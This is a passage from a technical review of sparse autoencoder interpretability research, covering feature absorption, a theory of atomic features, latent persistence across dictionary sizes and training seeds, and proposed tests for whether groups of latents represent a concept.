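Some of the components that the meta-SAE found look like the result of absorption. An "Einstein" latent that had absorbed "starts with E" would contain a "starts with E" component, which is what the meta-SAE found. Meta-latents might therefore help find missing group members, since every latent with that component is a candidate for the "starts with E" group. One latent could belong to several groups, which many clustering methods don't allow.

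### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume the opposite, that a fixed set of basic, or "atomic", features exists. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is exactly a sum of atomic feature directions, each scaled by a nonnegative strength, with at most $K$ features present at once. They also require any $2K$ directions to be distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the representation.

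From this they prove that, under the same condition on directions, no other exact dictionary can work with fewer active features per input than the atomic dictionary. An exact dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once as the atomic dictionary does.

The theorem assumes that feature strengths vary freely, so it is consistent with the coloured shapes example, where the nine combined latents need only one active latent and the six basic ones need two. A "blue square" latent adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it can describe every blue square exactly only if that ratio never changes. How far the theorem applies to a model therefore depends on how much the strengths of its features vary relative to one another.

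The central result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the share for the $j$-th most common feature. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)}.$$

The dictionary therefore recovers a feature only if it is common relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. As $m$ grows, that combined frequency shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more features and keeps those it already had. The result assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, that its limit on active latents equals $K$, and that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

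The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$ and $C = 1$, it covers about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 in one of 131,072. The constant in the proof is far larger than 1. Peng and colleagues note that dictionaries recover many more features than this in simulations, so the inequality is better read as a reason to expect features to persist than as an estimate of how many do.

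### When the theory rules out absorption

Parent and child features break the last assumption, because the child never occurs without the parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, in which each appearance of the parent comes with exactly one child. A dictionary recovers the whole family if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > \lfloor m/3 \rfloor} p_{(j)},$$

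where the frequencies now refer to families, each of which needs three latents. This version guarantees only that some latent is active at the right times for each feature. It doesn't fix the decoder directions, because for a parent with direction $f_1$ and a child with direction $f_2$,

$$z_p f_1 + z_c f_2 = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, f_1 + z_c\,(f_2 - \lambda f_1).$$

When both features have strength 1, setting $\lambda = -1$ gives full absorption, with the parent latent's activation at zero and the child's direction equal to $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues use these equal strengths in their proof that optimizing for sparsity favors absorption. Peng and colleagues instead allow the child to be much stronger than the parent on some inputs. A negative $\lambda$ would then require a negative parent activation, which an SAE can't produce. Their theorem also allows enough active latents to represent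 both parent and child, so the SAE doesn't need to use one fewer.

The two proofs are therefore compatible, and which one describes a real SAE depends on how feature strengths vary and how many latents may be active. However, another theoretical paper, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", even when the network does encode them.

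### Persistence in two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for features common in both datasets, and that large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained top-k SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents was 32 in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 128 in the two largest, and 64 in those between.

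To test the first prediction, they paired latents one to one between a dictionary and each larger one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder vectors. A latent counts as persistent if it has a partner in every larger dictionary. In the table, "original" means the planned number of active latents. The other columns replace only the smaller dictionary with one that uses 128 active latents.

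| Size | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The headline figure of about 70% is for dictionaries of 4,096 latents, which had the highest persistence of the three sizes. It fell to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron when latents were matched by the correlation of their activations instead. Persistence was lower at 32,768 latents, even though those dictionaries had only two larger ones to match. Size may not be the main reason latents fail to persist, since only 54.5% of the Gemini latents had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed. As the theory predicts, latents active on more texts were more likely to persist.

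To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data, such as sources with and without Wikipedia text. Across pairs of dictionaries, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% (median 1%) of the principal components of the same data. This gap suggests that similar data alone don't explain the matches. However, one mixture contained all the data in the others, so not every pair tests transfer to new data.

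### Splitting as a passing stage

The third prediction is the most relevant to groups. Peng and colleagues took categories with known parents: one- and two-letter word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomic ranks of species. For each category and dictionary, they found the single latent and threshold that best detected the category, then scored that pair on held-out examples. At every level, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average F1 score.

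For some letters, the parent's score fell and then recovered as the dictionary grew. The table shows the recall of the best Gemini latent for words that start with "a", measured on words with four different second letters.

| Size | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

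Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that mix several atomic features. Suppose a model has features for pets, cats and dogs. If the SAE has only one latent for them, it learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single latent is active for every pet. With three, it can learn one latent for each feature. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the latent for "ab" does contain part of the direction for "a".

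Allowing too few active latents has the same effect as having too few latents. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 active latents, parent recovery no longer fell. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. In the main experiment, the number of active latents rose with dictionary size, so the parent's return in the largest dictionaries can't be attributed to size alone.

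The evidence for molecules is partly circular. Peng and colleagues broke down the smaller dictionaries' directions using latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, so those latents count as pure by construction. The recall figures don't have this problem because they come from labelled words.

This example also shows a weakness in matching by direction. The best "a" latent points in mostly the same direction at all three sizes, so it could count as persistent while missing three quarters of the "ab" words. In the simulations, many directions also persisted even though their activation patterns didn't when the SAE had too few active latents.

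Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for parents and children without labels, using a stricter coverage test. The parent had to be active on at least about 70% of the child's texts, and the child on no more than half of the parent's. The parent also had to be at least five times as common on the child's texts as overall, which excludes any parent active on more than a fifth of all texts. After they removed links that skipped a generation, 114,762 pairs remained, some forming chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Some of these pairs may share a topic without being true hierarchies. Still, the result suggests that many general latents stay active alongside specific ones, which full absorption would prevent.

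### How far the two results conflict

The studies agree that small dictionaries are incomplete and that some latents are combinations, but they disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues think larger dictionaries learn combinations because combinations make the code sparser, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up once the dictionary is large enough and is allowed enough active latents.

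The main figure from Leask and colleagues measures how many latents in the larger dictionary are new, while the one from Peng and colleagues measures how many latents in the smaller dictionary survive in the larger one. If 700 of the smaller dictionary's 1,000 latents have a one-to-one match in a dictionary of 10,000, then 70% have persisted, but those matches make up only 7% of the larger dictionary. The other 9,300 latents could be new features, fragments or combinations.

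The sparsity settings could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Leask and colleagues kept the same penalty at every size, and the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. That is too few to keep parents and children apart in such large dictionaries, by Peng and colleagues' account. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments with more active latents would test this.

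More activity doesn't always help, though. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), small networks learned a task known to have a limited number of meaningful features. As dictionaries grew, the number of features that SAEs found levelled off if the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept rising if it was very weak, apparently because features split needlessly. A dictionary may therefore split features if its sparsity is either too high or too low.

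The dictionaries were also trained on different amounts of data. Every GPT-2 dictionary, including the one with 98,304 latents, was trained on 300 million tokens, whereas Peng and colleagues trained each of theirs on at least 2 billion samples, counting repeats. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one-to-one reproducibility keeps improving with more training data, so the larger GPT-2 dictionaries may have been trained on too little data.

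The remaining difference is that an embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual-stream activation belongs to one token and also helps predict later tokens. An embedding's contents can depend on how the text is phrased. Peng and colleagues had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary could reliably identify the continent from the city's name alone. They name residual streams as a natural next test.

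Evidence from other models is mixed. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also studied text embeddings, and found that some latents recurred across dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 latents while others split. In a transformer trained on molecules, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents had a match above 0.9 in a larger one in early layers, but only 55% to 65% did at other depths. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE latents for CLIP, an image and text model, with human labels. It subtracted the score of an untrained SAE because larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance. The latents matched the labels best in dictionaries of 512 latents for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs,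 and less well in larger ones.

### Does a persistent parent make the group unnecessary?

In the 131,072-latent dictionary, the parent latent for words that start with "a" detects at least 93% of the words with each of the four second letters, so a group could add little recall. A group helps much more in the 2,048-latent dictionary. The best single latent for "a" words there detects 24% of "ab" words, but the separate "ab" latent detects 87%, so a group with both detects at least 87%.

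A persistent parent would therefore replace the group if the concept has a parent feature and the dictionary recovers it. Users can't assume that theirs does. Leask and colleagues trained single-latent probes on eight labelled datasets using GPT-2, and the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across datasets with no simple trend. Checking whether a dictionary recovers a parent also takes the same labelled cases as finding the parent's missing children.

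Concepts with a continuous range of values would need groups even if the atomic theory were right. Peng and colleagues selected twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary and applied principal component analysis to their activations on the 366 dates of a leap year. This recovered geometric structure like that of the raw embeddings. Eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours. The researchers chose these latents by inspection, so the result shows that a small group can represent the dates, which none of the twelve latents could do alone, but it doesn't show that a standard method would find the group.

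### Whole groups across sizes

Research on persistence has mostly followed single latents. The closest test of groups is SAE stitching, in which Leask and colleagues replaced families of several latents at once. But they formed each family from cosine similarities between latents in two dictionaries, without reference to a concept, and measured reconstruction and sparsity. A swap could preserve both and still change which texts a detector for "starts with S" would flag.

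Groups based on co-activation may carry over poorly to larger dictionaries. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* reports that latents co-occur less often in larger SAEs, probably because of feature splitting. Latents that co-occur can jointly map a subspace, such as the days of the week. A clustering method that finds a weekday group in a small dictionary might therefore miss it in a large one, even if the large dictionary represents weekdays just as well.

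No one appears to have published a direct test of whether groups persist in larger dictionaries, though the tools for one exist. The test would start with a labelled concept and a complete definition of its group in a small dictionary. Researchers would map that group to a larger dictionary without using the labels, then use the labels and the original method to build a second group there. If groups persist, the two should agree in membership, span and readout.

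For the mapping, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, offer a measure that allows one latent to correspond to several. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's energy, the average squared activation. Optimal transport then moves the weight from one dictionary to the other, preferring latents with similar activation patterns. If $a(I)$ is the total weight of group $I$ and $P(I \times J)$ is the amount that moves from it to group $J$, the share that arrives is

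$$\theta_{I,J} = \frac{P(I \times J)}{a(I)}.$$

In the two-feature example, the parent latent has an energy of 0.25 without absorption and 0.20 with it. The best plan moves 80% of the original parent's weight to the new parent and 20% to the absorbing child, so a match keeps all the weight only if it includes both. Suvorikova and colleagues applied the measure only to dictionaries of equal size trained from different seeds. They caution that a high share doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the model.

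Each of the three comparisons can mislead on its own. Membership changes whenever a latent splits, even if the group works as before. Span is less sensitive, since absorption leaves it unchanged in the two-feature example, but it favours large groups. For example, in the 3,072 dimensions of a Gemini embedding, 300 random directions capture about 10% of an unrelated vector's squared length. The readout matters most for building a detector. Researchers would compare the two groups' recall and precision on held-out texts and check whether they miss the same texts, since groups with equal recall can miss different ones.

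The test would need three baselines: the best single latent at each dictionary size, random groups with similar numbers of latents and similar activity, and groups from a second dictionary trained at the original size. Without the third baseline, researchers could mistake ordinary variation between training runs for an effect of size. They would also need to run the comparison twice, once with a fixed number of active latents and once with a number that rises as the dictionary grows, because Peng and colleagues found that whether the parent latent disappears can depend on this setting.

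## Do features and groups reappear across training seeds?

Two SAEs with the same size, sparsity setting and training data can still differ because they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared top-k SAEs that differed only in these initial weights. Only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE when the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M. If a group is defined as a list of latents, it therefore matters whether a second training run would produce the same members, or at least a group with the same function.

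### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 100 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 100 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They do this separately for decoder and encoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

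The alternative is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if several latents share the same match. Suppose the first dictionary has two latents that lie 30° to either side of a latent in the second. Both have a cosine of 0.87 with it, so nearest-neighbour matching counts both as matched, while one-to-one matching must pair one of them with a different latent. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matched latents with either rule.

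A latent without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly, and with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

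The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of low overlap, since absorption becomes less common when more latents can be active. Overlap also fell with size in Peng and colleagues' text-embedding dictionaries, from 92% of latents matching across seeds at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768.

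Good reconstruction does not reliably predict whether latents will reappear. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's.

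### A reappearance probability for each latent

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For latent $i$ of one dictionary, the estimate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for latent } i}{95},$$

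where a match is any latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of latent $i$. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches.

The average probability was about 0.75, and relatively few latents were in the middle of the range. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored encoder directions. With longer training, up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

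Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

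To measure how much each kind matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Removing the stable latents worsened both much more.

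A group can need its unstable members even if removing them has little effect on average. The latent for "short" is active on one word, so removing it would hardly change the average loss over ordinary text, but without it a "starts with S" group would miss that word. Many unstable latents are narrow and respond to spelling, as absorbing latents for first letters do. A "starts with S" group might therefore keep its main latents from seed to seed while its absorbing latents change. The removal experiment can't confirm this, because it measured average effects and not recall for a concept.

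### One space, two sets of latents

An unstable latent may be missing from the second dictionary because that dictionary describes the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional space, and the first seed learns the coordinate axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The second learns

$$v_1 = \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

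These three directions also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.667 or −0.333, so no latent has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7, but the two sets span the same space. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would match all three latents. In larger spaces the cosines can be much lower. In 16 dimensions, two such sets can span the same space with no cosine above 0.25.

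The two dictionaries have the same span but aren't interchangeable, because latents can't have negative activations. The first seed reconstructs $(1,0,0)$ with one latent. The second would need activations of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33. Setting the negative activation to zero leaves two active latents and a squared error of 0.11. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that only reordering latents and rescaling them by positive factors leave an SAE exactly unchanged, though a group of latents that are active together can sometimes be changed in other ways that leave the SAE approximately unchanged.

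Which set training finds can also depend on the data. If most inputs lie along a single axis, the first dictionary is much sparser, so training should find that one. If inputs fill the space evenly, as with the uniform circle discussed earlier, neither set has an advantage and the result can depend on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this kind of instability in synthetic data with 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another twenty shared a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the eighty in nearly every run, while latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces those latents spanned were more similar between seeds than a random baseline.

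### From a shared subspace to a concept

In GPT-2 the evidence for shared subspaces is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues took the decoder directions of the unstable latents in seed $a$ and found the $r$ dimensions that best summarise them. They then measured how much of the unstable directions in seed $s$ lay within those dimensions:

$$\frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)} \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert^2}.$$

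The columns of $X^{(s)}$ are the unstable directions in seed $s$, and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects them onto the subspace from seed $a$. The result was close to the one obtained with seed $s$'s own best $r$ dimensions.

This subspace is large, however. The effective rank of the unstable latents, an estimate of how many dimensions they use, is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction. High overlap between subspaces of this size is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds that baseline. But Gerasimov and colleagues give a random baseline only for the synthetic data.

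A second test does suggest that the region is specific to unstable latents. A classifier trained to recognise these latents from their decoder directions alone reached an F1 score of about 0.73, and scored almost as well on a dictionary from another seed. Labelling every latent as unstable would have scored below 0.2.

Two seeds could have exactly the same unstable subspace without the small group for one concept being stable. Suppose the unstable latents span 450 dimensions, and each seed divides them into 90 groups of five. If the two divisions are unrelated, a group from one seed captures only about 1% of a direction from a group in the other, even though the combined span is identical.

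Testing this for a concept requires a control group of the same size, like the random groups proposed earlier for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Researchers would build a group for the concept in each dictionary and measure how much of the first group's directions lies in the span of the second. They would then repeat this with a random group of latents from the second dictionary. Five random directions would capture only 0.65% of a vector in 768 dimensions on average, but a random group of latents is a fairer baseline because latents in one dictionary may favour some dimensions over others. If the concept's group captured much more than the random group, its subspace would be stable in a sense that matters for detection.

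### Crowded latents and real matches

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that more crowded latents were more likely to reappear in the other training seeds. They studied top-k SAEs of 8,192 latents for Pythia 70M, and defined a latent's crowding as the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable. The subspace account also suggests this, since several similar directions give training more ways to divide the same space.

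Ranking latents by crowding placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency and 50% for guessing. Combining six statistics from a single training run, including these two, raised the figure to 87%. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2. Researchers might therefore be able to flag a group's least reliable members without training a second dictionary.

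A crowded latent could also pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched latents on the same text. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, and was highest, at 0.95, for the most crowded tenth of latents. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Most of the matches are therefore real, not arbitrary directions from a shared subspace.

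This check covered only latents that had matches, so it doesn't contradict the account of those that had none. The basis example is also compatible with the crowding result, because its three latents are at right angles, which makes them unstable without being crowded. Both studies also fed every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues warn probably makes dictionaries easier to match.

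Two latents that are active together may still affect the model differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from an image model, separately removed its match from another seed, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

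A cheaper comparison at the layer where the SAE operates predicted nearly all of these outcomes. It measures the difference between the two latents' contributions as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the activation patterns and $r$ is the ratio of the activation strengths. Even with the best value of $r$, this is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so an error of at most 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would fail even if both latents were active on exactly the same tokens. The usual threshold for a match is therefore too low to show that two latents are interchangeable.

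### Comparing groups by activation energy

One-to-one comparisons can't follow a concept that has one latent in the first seed and four in the second. The optimal transport measure of Suvorikova and colleagues, introduced earlier, can do so because it lets a latent's weight (its share of the activation energy) go to several others. Moving a unit of weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho_{jk}),$$

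where $\rho_{jk}$ is the cosine between their activation patterns.

In their model of splitting, several child latents have the same direction as the parent, and each is active on a separate part of the parent's inputs. Each child receives a share of the parent's weight equal to its share of the parent's energy, so the group receives all of the weight. If four children divide the energy equally, each receives 25% of the weight and has an activation cosine of only 0.5 with the parent, so no single child is a close match.

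Their model of absorption divides the parent's energy as described earlier for the two-feature example, and it also accounts for the child's. The cheapest plan from the dictionary without absorption to the one with it moves these amounts:

| From the original dictionary | To the new parent | To the absorbing child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, energy 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Child, energy 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

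Together, the two new latents receive all of the parent's energy, but only 83% of their energy comes from the parent, because the absorbing latent also represents the child feature. These shares are like recall and precision, and two groups match well only if both are high.

The two directions can differ greatly. In two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 99% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight.

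The plan has to send every latent's weight somewhere, even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles that latent, so a high share does not always mean a good match. To account for this, the measure can count only weight that moves at a low cost. For example, a cost limit of 0.6 requires an activation cosine of at least 0.7. The shares also depend on the text. When the researchers compared stories about animals with stories about families, 91 of 120 tests found a difference in how the same latents corresponded.

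Weighting by energy also gives rare latents little influence on a group's score, although they account for much of the disagreement between seeds. In dictionaries for three larger models, the least energetic latents together held 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. A group could therefore keep most of its energy across seeds and still lose the members that detect rare cases.

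### Training for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between seeds and choose training methods that improve it. Otherwise, researchers have to label and interpret the latents again after every run. The paper's measure matches latents one-to-one between seeds and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. Top-k SAEs on language-model activations reached about 0.80. That average could come from 70% of pairs with a cosine of 0.97 and the rest with 0.40, so it isn't the percentage of latents that match.

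They also use a result from sparse coding to explain when agreement is possible. If the data contain enough different sparse combinations, and no two sparse codes produce the same vector, only one dictionary fits exactly, apart from the order and scale of its latents. In synthetic data that met these conditions, top-k SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an activation penalty. On real activations, however, Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an activation penalty to be more stable than top-k SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, although in the GPT-2 study the SAEs with the penalty reconstructed the activations less well.

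*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) restricts the directions that an SAE can learn. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of 32,000 representative points. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average matched cosine of 0.93 across runs, compared with 0.54 for a top-k SAE. The two had almost the same reconstruction quality.

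Some of this stability may come from shared initialisation. The published code deterministically starts each latent at one of the representative points, so runs that use the same points start with the same decoder directions. Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that attributes the method's stability to its initialisation and the metric. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried the method on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

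They had more success when they pooled the decoder directions from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on single-latent probing and automatic labelling, and slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions. But pooling removes latents that seldom reappear, and these may include the members of a group that cover a concept's unusual cases.

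*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single encoder step with repeated optimisation to find the best activations for each input, both during and after training. Across four vision and language settings, this improved the agreement of decoder directions by 17.6% and that of activations by 35.9%, relative to the average of six SAE designs. The improvement in activations matters more for most group readouts, which use the activations. The extra optimisation requires more compute for each input.

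### Tests of whole groups

These methods measure success one latent at a time. The closest test of groups comes from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which trained SAEs on the vectors that the language model Qwen3.5-2B uses to score possible output tokens, then examined which groups of tokens each SAE associated with a given contrast. An SAE trained with a new seed recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens on which two earlier runs agreed, compared with 43% to 49% for a simpler nearest-neighbour method and under 2% for unrelated contrasts. This is evidence that the groups have a reproducible core, but the test left out tokens on which the first two runs disagreed, and the full groups varied between runs. The groups also consisted of output tokens, not latents that detect a concept in text.

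Li extends the ablation test to groups by replacing one latent with up to eight from the other seed, each chosen to bring their combined contribution closer to the original. In the basis example, for an input of $(1,0,0)$, the best single latent from the second seed leaves an error of 0.56, above Li's limit of 0.25, while two latents together leave 0.11. A group can therefore reproduce a latent that has no individual match, though the test still starts from a latent rather than a concept.

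No one appears to have built groups for the same labelled concept in several seeds and compared them as detectors. Such a test would have to limit how much the readout can learn from labels. A classifier with trained weights and enough latents can approximate a linear probe from almost any set of directions, so it would give similar results in every seed even if the groups had nothing in common. Small groups with fixed readouts would avoid this, and a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen latents would show how much of the agreement came from the labels.

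## Testing whether a group represents a concept

Groups built from several training seeds can match one another and still all misrepresent the concept in the same way, so researchers should also test whether each group represents the concept. They should fix the group's members, weights, readout and threshold before testing, because adjusting them after seeing the results fits the group to the test.

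| Test | Measure | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of case | Recall on kinds of case left out when choosing members | Best single latent at the same false-positive rate | The group does no better than the single latent |
| Near misses | Precision on texts that resemble the concept but lack it | The same texts, edited to contain the concept | The group is active about equally often on both |
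| Need for each member | Loss of recall or effect as members are removed, singly and together | Smaller groups made from the same members | A smaller group does as well |
| Joint removal | Change in the model's behaviour, on the concept and on other tasks | Each member alone, and random groups of equal size and activity | Random groups have a similar effect, or other tasks suffer as much |
| Repetition | The same results in new contexts, seeds and dictionary sizes | Ordinary variation between training runs | The group passes only where the researchers built it |

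New kinds of examples test a group more strictly than new examples of the kinds used to choose it. In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, the best latent for words starting with "a" detected every word starting with "ah" but only 24% of those starting with "ab". Researchers who chose and tested a group using only "ah" words would stop at that one latent and report perfect recall.

If a group counts as active whenever any of its members is active, adding a member can never lower its recall. Comparing recall alone therefore favours larger groups. A fair comparison between a group and a single latent lowers the latent's threshold, where possible, until it makes as many false detections as the group.

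For a weekday group, near misses would include "weekend", "daily" and the character called Friday in *Robinson Crusoe*. Random text is a much easier comparison. Tigges and colleagues report that, when the alternative is random text, a description of a neuron predicts with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires. That figure doesn't measure how well the description excludes similar text. Near misses are rarer in ordinary text than in a test that uses them, so precision on ordinary text has to be measured separately.

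Joint removal needs random groups as a control because removing any set of latents disturbs the model. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves under simplified assumptions that the possible side effects of changing a latent grow with the overlap between its decoder direction and the others. If ten members each have an activation of 1 and a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.1 to some unrelated direction, removing them all shifts the activation vector by 1.0 along that unrelated direction.

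A random group with the same size and activity may still not be a fair control. Ablating five latents with activations of 1 removes a vector of length 2.2 if their directions are at right angles, and of length 5 if they all point the same way. A concept's latents are more likely to point in similar directions than random latents are, so the control should also match the length of the removed vector.

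### Scoring on the labels that chose the members

Group members chosen using a probe trained on labelled texts will usually classify those texts well, whether or not they represent the concept. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents that are each active at random on half of 40 labelled texts, 20 of which contain the concept. On average, about 1.5 of these latents will classify at least 32 of the texts correctly. About another 1.5 will classify at least 32 incorrectly, and a probe can use those by giving them negative weights. On new texts, each of these latents would be right half the time.

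Choosing the features on one set of texts and scoring the group on another removes this error. Researchers can also repeat the whole selection with shuffled labels, which shows what score the procedure reaches when there is no concept to find.

Testing on separate texts from the same source doesn't remove accidental associations, such as the earlier one between Welsh and legal notices. The test set needs Welsh novels and English legal notices to expose that association.

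A third kind of circularity arises when the same probe is used both to choose the group's members and to provide the correct answers for the test. The group's score then rises when it repeats the probe's mistakes and falls when it corrects them. Spelling tasks avoid this because a word's true first letter is known without a probe.

When a concept has absorption, leaving out whole kinds of case can leave gaps in the group, since a group chosen without the word "short" will miss that word. Researchers can rotate which words they leave out, average the recall on the left-out words, and then build the final group using all the words. The average is an estimate of how well the group will detect the concept in kinds of case that nobody thought to include.

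### When each member looks unnecessary

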